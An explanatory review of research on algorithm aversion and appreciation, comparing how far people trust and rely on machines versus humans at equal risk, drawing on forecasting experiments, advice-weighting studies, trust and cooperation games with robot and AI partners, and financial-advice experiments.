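# Whether people trust machines and people differently when the risk is the same

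## What it takes to compare trust in a machine with trust in a person

Researchers who study trust in machines ask when people will depend on a computer, a robot or an automated vehicle, and whether they would depend on a person more readily. Suppose a passenger crossing a city at night can choose between a taxi with a human driver and a driverless car, and the city's transport authority says that both crash equally often. If she still prefers one, something other than the chance of a crash must explain her preference. Researchers want to know whether people in her position tend to prefer the same option, and how strongly.

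*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces the belief that people distrust machine judgement to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book showed that statistical formulas made better predictions than human experts. The experts doubted this, and psychologists came to take such distrust for granted decades before anyone tested it by experiment. The experiments gave conflicting results. People who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. But people working on logic problems found the same argument more convincing if they were told that an "expert system" had produced it, not a person. Some of this disagreement is real, and some comes from loosely defined terms and comparisons between unlike things.

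### Trust and reliance

Most of this research uses the definition of trust in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another human, so researchers can use the same definition to compare trust in each. Trust is relevant only when the person needs the agent and has something at stake.

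Reliance is what people do, such as following advice or handing over a task. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because other factors also affect whether people rely on something. An operator may trust an autopilot but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so is not worth the effort. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, asked practitioners how far they trusted a forecast and found that the answer did not affect how much they used it. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, point to earlier work in which people's stated preference for human advice did not predict whose advice they took. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers often treat trust and reliance as the same thing. It therefore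 always matters whether a study asked people questions or observed what they did.

The trust gap is trust in the human minus trust in the machine for the same task, and the reliance gap is calculated the same way. If 70 of 100 passengers accept a ride with a human driver and 60 of 100 other passengers accept a ride in a self-driving car, the reliance gap is 10 percentage points. A negative gap means that people trust or rely on the machine more.

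Overtrust is trust that exceeds an agent's reliability. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Automation bias is the narrower error of following a machine's output when it is wrong and available evidence contradicts it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, separate errors of commission, where someone acts on a bad recommendation without checking it, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. People can also trust machines too little. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

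### Three meanings of algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the field its best-known term. The paper uses "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting, which includes a simple regression as well as modern AI. Researchers have since used "algorithm aversion" for at least three different things, and a person can show any one of them without the others.

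One meaning of algorithm aversion is a preference for the human when both perform equally well. The passenger who picks the taxi when crash rates are equal has this preference, even if she has never seen either vehicle make a mistake. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020) used a broad version of this idea in *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, a review of 84 experiments. They counted people as averse if they chose humans over algorithms, used human support more often or judged human actions more favourably. In *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024) concluded that the field still had no shared understanding of what the term meant or how to measure it.

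Another explanation, which Dietvorst and colleagues proposed and tested with bonus payments at stake, is that people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error. In their example, a driver leaves her usual route, loses 20 minutes and shrugs it off, but becomes reluctant to use her GPS again when it makes the same mistake. She may have preferred the GPS to begin with. Logg and colleagues note that participants in the control conditions of the 2015 experiments, who had no experience of either forecaster, chose the algorithm more often than the human. They add that later papers have nonetheless cited the work as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. bidt's *algorithm aversion*, an entry by a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, describes the same change in the term's meaning, from a reaction to observed errors to any negative bias in judging an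 algorithm.

The third usage covers people who reject machine advice that is correct, or at least better than their own judgement. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (Burton and colleagues, 2020) defines aversion as the reluctance of human forecasters to use "superior but imperfect algorithms". This definition doesn't include a second adviser. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) blends the usages, describing people who reject an algorithm in favour of their own opinion or other people's, although these are very different alternatives. People can also reject an algorithm without distrusting it. In the economic model of *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a worker overrides an algorithm that he knows is more accurate than he is, because following it would signal that he has little skill.

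Algorithm aversion, in the strict sense that is useful for the passenger's problem, is trusting or using a machine less than a person who performs no better. Algorithm appreciation, a term Logg and colleagues introduced, is giving more weight to advice because it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person.

### What "same risk" requires

A fair comparison between a driverless car and a taxi driver requires equal crash rates and equally severe crashes, since one dented door per thousand trips and one death per thousand trips are the same crash rate. People must also receive the same information about both and have the same options with each. If a passenger can tell the taxi driver to slow down but cannot do so in the driverless car, she gives up more control in the car, and her choice may reflect that alone.

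The neatest way to keep the facts equal is to give everyone the same advice and change only its label. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth, and then guessed again. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and the rest that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged those estimates. Accurate final answers earned entry to a raffle for a $10 bonus, which gave participants some reason to take the task seriously.

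The outcome measure in such studies is usually the weight of advice, which expresses how far someone moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses 143 pounds, sees the advice of 163 and settles on 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0 and someone who adopts it entirely scores 1. The measure is undefined if the first guess already equals the advice. In the photograph experiment, the average was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human label. A participant who began at 143 would end at 152 with the first weight and at 149 with the second. The effect size d, which is the difference between the two group means divided by their standard deviation,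 was 0.42. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small. For yes-or-no judgements, where nobody can move part of the way, researchers instead use the switching rate, which is the share of decisions in which a person changes a first answer after receiving advice.

People can receive identical advice and still see different risks. "An algorithm ran calculations" may suggest more skill than "the average estimate of participants". In another of the experiments by Logg and colleagues, the human adviser was a single fellow participant, whom people might reasonably expect to do worse than an algorithm. In such cases the label changes perceived competence, meaning how good people believe the adviser to be, whatever its record. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research in which the framing of human and algorithmic advisers changed their perceived competence, which helped produce aversion to algorithms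 in some studies and appreciation of them in others. Logg and colleagues varied their descriptions between experiments for this reason, which guards against the effect of one odd phrase but not against a general belief that algorithms are good with numbers.

A stricter design tells people how well each agent does. Schaap and colleagues asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income and to choose between a human expert and an algorithm. For each option, a table listed the expected profit (3% or 21%) and whether the participant kept the final say. Across all the combinations, answers averaged 3.75 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and lower numbers favoured the expert. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The investments were also imaginary, and expected profits don't show how likely or how large the losses might be.

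Kotzian and colleagues found that people noticed when a human forecaster had outperformed the alternative, but saw an algorithm as better only when its lead was much larger. Two agents can therefore have the same stated record and still seem unequally safe to the person choosing. If people trust them differently, the reason may be that they believe the risks differ.

### Why the human comparison matters

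If a machine in an experiment gives people correct advice and they reject it 40% of the time, a researcher who looked no further could report algorithm aversion in the loose sense, and many would. The experiment might also include a human comparison condition, a second arm in which a person gives the same advice. If people reject that advice 42% of the time, reliance is 60% for the machine and 58% for the human, so the trust gap (human minus machine) is minus 2 points. These people are reluctant to take advice from either source, not averse to machines in particular. With 100 people making one decision each in each arm, chance alone could easily produce a gap of seven points in either direction, so the machine's small lead would not be evidence that people trust it more.

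People's reluctance to take advice is well documented. Someone who receives an estimate from one randomly chosen person, and wants to be accurate, should generally average it with their own, which corresponds to a weight of advice of 0.5. According to Logg and colleagues, people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the other person's estimate. Researchers who test only machine advice can easily mistake this general reluctance for an attitude toward machines.

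Kotzian and colleagues argue that the standard design makes this mistake even more likely. Participants first work out their own forecast from raw data and then decide whether to give it up for an algorithm's. They have put effort into their own forecast and know how they arrived at it, whereas the algorithm's reasoning is hidden. They might be just as reluctant to accept a human forecast whose reasoning was hidden, but most studies do not include one. When Kotzian and colleagues instead gave people two ready-made forecasts, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm, they found very little aversion to the algorithm. The standard design is useful for learning whether a manager will give up her own forecast for a better one, but it cannot show whether she would have treated a colleague's forecast any differently.

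The same error occurs in reverse with overtrust. Suppose 80% of visitors to a building follow a guide robot down a corridor although a sign plainly points the other way. If 85% would follow a human steward past the same sign, then people defer to guides in general, and slightly less to the robot than to a person. Visitors may still be trusting the robot too much, because overtrust compares trust with reliability and can be established without a human comparison group. Such a group is needed to show that machines attract more overtrust than people do, which matters for interpreting Robinette's experiment, in which volunteers followed a robot during a staged fire. A single wrong turn is also weak evidence of overtrust. Following a guide who is right 95 times in 100 is reasonable, and it will lead people astray the other five times unless they can see that something is wrong.

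### Two expectations

One of the two main theoretical predictions about a fair comparison is that people will apply the same social rules to machines as to each other. Lee and See cite work from the 1990s by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, which found that people can react to computers much as they do to human collaborators. Dominant users tended to like software that used firm phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to like software that made suggestions, much as people like others who resemble them. If trust works this way too, people should trust machines and humans about equally when the risk is the same, and whatever raises or lowers trust in a person should do the same for a machine.

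The rival view is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and so react more strongly when they fail. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists inflated expectations of accuracy as one likely reason people abandon algorithms after an error, along with doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. On this view, the gap in trust should be small or favour the machine until the machine makes a mistake, and then shift towards the human.

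High expectations alone do not explain aversion to machines, though. Suppose people expect a machine to be right 99% of the time and a person 85%, and then see both achieve 90%. If they combine the old expectation with the new evidence in the same proportions for both, their trust in the machine will fall and their trust in the person will rise, but they will still trust the machine somewhat more because it started higher. To end up preferring the person, they must give the machine's errors extra weight, perhaps because they think a person will improve and a machine will not. An experiment can distinguish this extra weight from the effect of high expectations only if it measures trust in both agents before and after the error.

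## Forecasting experiments that named algorithm aversion

Dietvorst and colleagues' five 2015 experiments compared people who had seen a forecaster's errors with people who had not. Participants forecast real outcomes from real data and then bet on the accuracy of either a human forecaster or a statistical model. The researchers varied whose forecasts each participant saw before betting.

### Betting on a model after seeing it err

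In the first experiment, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. They received eight facts about each applicant, including test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile rank for success among classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had used the records of hundreds of past students to build a model that made the same predictions from the same facts.

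Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true answers. A third made forecasts and also saw the model's, and the control group did neither. Everyone then forecast the results of ten more applicants, with a $1 bonus for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine the bonus for all ten.

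The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not.

Two more experiments moved to a task in which the model had a far bigger lead. Participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of airline passengers departing from them. The model missed the true rank by about 4 places on average and the participants by about 8. In the larger of these experiments, 1,036 people recruited online bet on a single forecast worth up to $1. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the original data, gives the number in each group who bet on the model:

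| What participants saw before betting | Bet on the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts only | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts only | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

When the groups are combined in pairs, 57% of the people who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Practicing the task and seeing their own errors made almost no difference. Of the people who had done so, 51% bet on the model, compared with 49% of those who had not, even though participants missed by nearly twice as much as the model.

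Across the five experiments, the model outperformed the human in 83% of the cases where people saw both forecasters, so most of these people could tell which was better. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people who had seen the model do better, they still found the drop in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. In the smaller airline experiment, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers ran the larger airline experiment as a check because they had seen weaker results in some earlier studies of the same kind.

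In the earlier experiments, participants bet on either the model's forecasts or their own. In the last experiment, each of 354 new participants was paired with someone from the first experiment, saw whatever that person had seen, and then chose between that person's forecasts and the model's. Again, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it.

This is the only one of the five experiments that compares trust in a machine with trust in another person, and the falls in confidence are less uneven than in the rest. On a five-point scale, seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model by about 0.4 points, and seeing the other person's forecasts lowered confidence in that person by about 0.2. In the first experiment, where people were judging themselves, confidence in the model fell by about 0.5 and confidence in themselves by less than 0.1. People do lose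 confidence in another person who makes errors, but they lose more in the model, even though its errors are smaller.

### Why the result is not a general dislike of algorithms

The control groups were willing to bet on the model, which shows that the aversion Dietvorst and colleagues found is a reaction to errors people have seen. Part of that reaction is reasonable, because someone who has greatly overestimated a forecaster should lose some confidence after seeing its record. In the airline experiment, control participants expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when its actual rate was equivalent to 6. People who had watched it expected about 15. But participants also overestimated themselves, expecting 17 exact answers when they managed the equivalent of 2, and their expectations of themselves also halved with practice.

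Even with these lower expectations, those who had seen both forecasters thought, on average, that the model would miss by 6.5 places and that they themselves would miss by 8.3, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. One reason may be that, across the experiments, most people who rated their confidence in the human and the model equally chose the human, so people generally had to be clearly more confident in the model to bet on it.

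Participants also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This fits the idea that people forgive a person's errors because they expect the person to do better next time. But that expectation gave participants little reason to bet on a human here, because only one forecast remained in the airline experiments, and nobody received feedback during the ten forecasts that counted in the business-school task.

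These are reactions to the statistical formulas of the early 2010s, and people may expect different things of newer systems. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) still take the central claim as established, that people judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than an identical human one. Their two studies, with 1,199 participants, examine how far this depends on whether the task is conventionally done by a human or an algorithm.

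### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues came to what looks like the opposite conclusion four years later. Their photograph experiment, in which people guessed a stranger's weight, was one of several in which participants saw identical advice with different labels. Each time, people gave more weight to the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it:

| What people estimated | Description of the human source | Weight of advice, algorithm | Weight of advice, human | Gap (human minus algorithm) |
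|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart position of a pop song | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| A stranger's weight | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision-making. Researchers who made accurate predictions had a better chance of winning a $100 prize. On average, they predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. Participants had given the human advice about 0.1 less weight.

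Participants also preferred the algorithm when they had to choose an adviser. For advice on the stranger's weight, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm over another participant, perhaps because a single participant seemed less competent.

People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of all 314. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved about halfway towards the single person's estimate and nearly all the way towards the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's.

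The preference for algorithmic advice was weaker among experts. Logg and colleagues gave four tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. One task used the photograph, and the other three asked for the probability of an event, such as Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

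That looks like reluctance to take advice from anyone. There were also few professionals, and they differed from the public in more than expertise. Not every trained group behaves this way. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point rejected correct algorithmic advice 44.4% of the time, about as often as the general public (45.1%).

### Reconciling aversion and appreciation

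Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues never learned how well the algorithm had performed. Neither did the control groups in the 2015 experiments, which either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. The two sets of experiments produced similar results under these similar conditions, but the results diverge once people can see errors.

The designs also differ in whose estimate participants could choose instead of the algorithm's. Logg and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by repeating the control condition of the airline task with 403 new people, none of whom had seen any forecasts. In the group choosing between the model's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the model's, compared with 66% in the group choosing between the model's estimate and their own.

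Both groups were about equally confident in the model, with average ratings of 3.80 and 3.72 out of 5. Their confidence in the human differed, averaging 2.86 when people rated themselves and 2.53 when they rated a stranger. So the 22-point difference in choices had little to do with attitudes to machines. That difference is also larger than the 14-point drop caused by seeing the model err in the big airline experiment, although the two figures come from different samples.

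The 2015 experiments contain similar evidence about self-confidence. In one of them, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, but some earned a bonus for landing within 20 percentiles of the truth while others had to be more precise. The people with the easier target were less likely to bet on the model. They trusted it as much as the others did but had more confidence in themselves.

When the alternative is another person and nobody has yet seen an error, people prefer the algorithm or show no clear preference. The 2025 experiments by Kotzian and colleagues and by Schaap and colleagues are consistent with this. The idea that people generally prefer human forecasters has not held up well. There is better evidence that people prefer them after seeing an algorithm err. The 2015 experiment that used another person's forecasts found this preference, and participants' confidence in their own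 forecasts could not explain it.

### Letting people change the forecast

People who abandon a model because they know it will sometimes be wrong might keep it if they could step in when they suspect an error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this by asking 288 people to predict how high-school students had scored on a standardised maths test. Everyone was told that a model was available and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy.

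When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. Among participants who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, as did 73% of those who could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Participants who could make changes also made more accurate forecasts and earned larger bonuses, because more of them used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom to adjust the model's forecasts people needed before they would choose it. When they could not adjust the forecasts, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. A change of 2 percentiles can barely reduce the model's typical error of 17.5, and people with that limit adjusted by only 1.3 on average. People seem to have wanted some say in the forecast and cared much less about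 how much they had.

In a third experiment, 818 people made a round of forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for another round. Those who had been allowed to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose a model again. This matters because these participants had seen their results, whereas the earlier participants had only read about the model's average error.

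An experiment in a new setting also found that people are more likely to choose an algorithm when they can adjust its forecasts. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, with up to £5 for accuracy. Participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by about 80 bikes on average. Among those who could change each forecast by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not change the forecasts. The average error was 110 bikes in the first group and 128 in the second.

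Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants graphs of how the model used each piece of information. This made little difference. Of the people who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers calculated that they would need nearly 1,300 people to reliably detect an effect on accuracy of the size they observed.

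All of these experiments compared a model's forecasts with the participant's own. In a supplementary experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were also more willing to use forecasts from another participant, who was not an expert, when they could modify those forecasts. People appear to want some control over human forecasts as well. If so, a lack of control would produce a trust gap only when people have less control over the machine than over the person.

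### Preferring a chance of being exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, proposed that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before, which they call diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12. Someone who feels this way can have good reason to choose the forecaster who is less accurate on average, even if they don't dislike machines.

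Suppose a bakery manager needs to know how many boxes of pastries she will sell tomorrow. A model always misses by 4 boxes. An experienced colleague is exactly right on half of all days and misses by 10 boxes on the others, which makes an average miss of 5. Suppose also that the manager's annoyance at an error equals its square root, a simple curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens. Her average annoyance with each forecaster is:

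model: √4 = 2

colleague: ½ × √0 + ½ × √10 ≈ 1.58

She prefers the colleague, which is rational given how she feels about errors. She would keep preferring the colleague until the colleague's miss on bad days reached 16 boxes, because ½ × √16 = 2. The colleague's average miss would then be 8 boxes, twice the model's. Whether the forecaster is human plays no part in the calculation, so she would choose the model if it were the erratic forecaster and the colleague the steady one.

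Her choice loses money if every box of error costs the bakery the same amount, but under other payment rules it would not. In the airline experiments of 2015, an exact forecast earned $1 and each place of error took away 15 cents, so a miss of 7 places or more earned nothing. A forecaster who always missed by 4 places would have earned 40 cents per forecast. One who was exact half the time and missed by 10 places otherwise would have averaged 50 cents, despite a larger average error of 5 places. The bonus could therefore reward a gamble on being exactly right. Participants still earned less by betting on themselves, because their own forecasts earned 30 cents on average and the real model's would have earned them 49.

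Dietvorst and Bharti ran nine studies with 4,820 participants. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes some of them. In one, people paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. Since they were choosing between models, distrust of machines cannot explain their preference.

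In other studies, participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As outcomes became harder to predict, more people chose their own, even when they recognised that the algorithm would do better on average. They cared more about making a perfect forecast, and believed they had a better chance of doing so than the algorithm did.

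On the square-root curve, unpredictability can hurt an accurate forecaster more than an inaccurate one. Suppose a model misses by 1 unit and a person by 10, and a less predictable market adds 2 units to both errors. The annoyance caused by the model rises by 0.73, from 1 to 1.73, while the annoyance caused by the person rises by 0.30, from 3.16 to 3.46. The model still causes less annoyance, but its advantage has shrunk, so less self-confidence would be enough to tip the choice toward the person.

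Dietvorst has also found that people judge algorithms against a performance goal when they should be comparing them with the alternative. In one experiment, described in another Chicago Booth article, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better.

Diminishing sensitivity cannot fully account for the 2015 results. In the airline experiments, every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. Even among people who thought the model was more likely to be perfect than they were, the share betting on it fell from 63% to 55% after they had seen it perform. The desire for a perfect forecast may explain some of the aversion, but it would have led these people to bet on the model.

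*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* (2021) asked a representative sample how many errors they would accept from algorithms in areas such as credit scoring. This survey also found no sign that additional errors mattered less and less. However, it asked about the number of wrong decisions, while Dietvorst and Bharti studied how far a single forecast missed. Someone could be indifferent between a forecast that misses by 10 and one that misses by 12, and still object to every additional person wrongly refused a loan.

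Chicago Booth's article extrapolates a long way from these experiments when it suggests that the same preference could delay the adoption of self-driving cars. The worst that could happen in any of the forecasting tasks was losing a bonus, usually of a few dollars. People can easily stop caring about the size of an error when a very bad forecast costs them no more than a moderately bad one. In a car, a larger error can mean a death instead of a scraped bumper, and there is no reason to assume that people's concern levels off in the same way.

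### Tasks that seem to need intuition

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. They ran four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two online field studies with more than 56,000. In a companion article, *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) explain that consumers often assume algorithms will be less effective at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion. On this account, people avoid the algorithm because they doubt its competence.

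How objective a task seems can change. According to Boston University's summary of the research, people were more likely to click on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it presented dating as a choice best made with quantifiable data. A click shows interest, but it doesn't show that people would rely on the advice when something is at stake. Castelo and colleagues also found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed to understand emotion more as humans do.

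Some ratings from the 2015 experiments fit this account. When the task was to judge business-school applicants, participants thought humans were better than the model at detecting exceptions and treating each case individually. They saw no human advantage in either when the task was to rank states by airline traffic. The model had outperformed the human forecasters in both tasks.

The dating experiment by Logg and colleagues is harder to explain, because romantic attraction is highly subjective, yet people gave more weight to the algorithm's advice about it. Perhaps asking for a number between 1 and 100 made the task feel like ordinary estimation. It may also have mattered that the human advice came from 48 strangers who knew nothing special about the couple. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to those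 of a computer system. Friends know things about a person's taste that strangers do not and a computer system may not, so preferring their recommendations is weak evidence of distrust in machines.

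## Games and advice with real money at stake

In the forecasting experiments, people who backed the wrong forecaster missed out on a bonus. Economists also use games in which participants hand over money they already hold, and the partner can keep it. Researchers have run some of these games with both human and machine partners. The games come closer to equal risk than most experiments on trust, because the possible loss is the same whoever the partner is. Someone who hands over $6 and gets nothing back loses $6, whether the partner is a robot or a stranger. Researchers still have to match the chance of losing the money, and what participants know about that chance, between the two kinds of partner.

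### Sending money to a person or a robot

In the trust game, a sender starts with, say, $10 and chooses how much to send to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, so if she sends $6, the receiver gets $18 and decides how much to give back. She ends up with $13 if the receiver returns half (the $4 she kept plus $9) and $4 if the receiver returns nothing. The amount she sends measures how much she relies on the receiver.

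If a receiver returns half of the tripled money with probability p and otherwise returns nothing, each dollar sent brings back 1.5 × p dollars on average, so sending is profitable on average when p is above two-thirds. If a human and a robot both share 70% of the time, a dollar sent to either brings back $1.05 on average. A sender who knows this and cares only about her own money will send both the same amount. Someone who sends less to the robot either doubts that it shares 70% of the time or cares who ends up with the money.

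Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2020), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, matched the risk by programming robots to return money as human receivers had done in the same situation. People invested similar amounts in humans and robots. Their reactions to being repaid or let down differed in social emotions such as gratitude and guilt, which concern another party, but their other emotions were much the same. Researchers who used a questionnaire about social emotions to measure trust could easily infer a gap that does not appear in how much people invest.

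### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

The sender's choice shows whether she expects the receiver to share. The receiver already has the money when he chooses and has nothing to fear from the sender, so his choice doesn't show what he expects of her. Experiments that put people in both positions have found that senders treat machines much like humans, but receivers treat machines noticeably worse than humans.

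Some of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each player earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns $5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting always pays more, by $2 if the other player cooperates and by $1 if the other player defects. People who cooperate anyway usually do so because they care about the other player or about fairness.

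*Algorithm Exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared human and AI partners in nine experiments with about 2,000 participants. According to a press release from Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität Munich, quoted in Mind Matters' *Researchers*, most people expected the AI to be as ready to cooperate as a human, but they were much less ready to cooperate in return. Bahador Bahrami, one of the senior researchers, said that people were "fine with letting the machine down" and did not report much guilt about it. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites two other studies in which people cooperated less with autonomous agents than with humans.

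A player who expects the machine to cooperate and defects anyway is counting on it to behave well, because she gets the $5 only if it cooperates. She trusts it about as much as she would trust a person, but feels less obliged to treat it fairly. A distrustful player would also defect, to avoid ending up with nothing, so a researcher who recorded only the lower rate of cooperation could mistake it for distrust. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher also needs to know what players expected the machine to do.

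### When the partner lets people down

Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), gave 44 people $50 each to use in a version of the trust game. Participants first solved maths problems so that the money would feel earned, but everyone received it regardless of how well they did. In each of five rounds they lent between $1 and $13 to a "runner", who steered through a virtual maze collecting boxes worth money. The runner then chose how much to send back. Participants kept whatever they had at the end.

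For some participants the runner was a researcher posing as another participant, and for others it was a NAO, a small humanoid robot. Both followed the same recorded script. In the third and fourth rounds the runner let the participant down in one of three ways:

- In the ability condition, the runner bumped into buildings and wandered into areas with no boxes.
- In the benevolence condition, the runner mainly collected red boxes, which earned money only for the runner, and left the ones whose earnings the two could share.
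- In the integrity condition, the runner performed well but sent back less than promised, for no visible reason.

The participant got back the same amount in all three conditions, so neither the partner nor the reason for the failure changed the size of the loss. Most studies match their conditions much less closely.

The effects of the three failures on ratings and loans did not depend on whether the partner was a robot or a human. The team had expected clumsiness to damage trust more when it came from the robot, on the theory that people expect near-perfect performance from machines, and selfishness to do more damage when it came from the human. Clumsy running lowered ratings of the runner's ability more than the other failures did, but otherwise the three failures had similar effects. Over time, participants took more risk with the robot than with the human.

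However, forty-four people, or about seven for each combination of partner and failure, are too few to show that the effects are the same. Even comparing everyone paired with the robot to everyone paired with the human would reliably detect only a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, about twice the effect of the algorithm label in the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues. Participants might have lent more to the robot because it sat on a desk near them, while the human runner went to another room.

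### Preferring human advice and following both

Bad investment advice can lose a participant's money, even though the adviser doesn't take it. Kappes and colleagues (2026) ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 participants. Most people preferred human advice, but human and AI advice influenced their decisions about equally.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a 2023 conference poster by Musso and Andreas Kappes, describes two experiments with the same pattern, one with 138 people and the other with 578. The two reports may share data, so they should not count as independent confirmations. Participants first rated their preference for an adviser from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). They then played an investment game with real incentives, for 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In each round they chose an investment,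 received advice from a human or an AI, and made a final choice.

The average preference in the first experiment was 56.78, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between the two sources. The second experiment replicated these results.

People can slightly prefer one kind of adviser and still rely equally on both, because only choosing an adviser forces them to compare the two. Suppose everyone in a group values human advice at 51 out of 100 and AI advice at 50. If each person can have only one adviser, all of them will choose the human. If each person instead receives advice from one source and decides how far to follow it, the one-point difference will hardly show. A majority for the human therefore shows how many people lean that way, but little about how strongly. In these experiments, people who strongly preferred one kind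 of adviser did give more weight to its advice.

In another set of investment experiments, reported in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) gave 1,176 people recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, with incentives for investing well. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often, but most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser.

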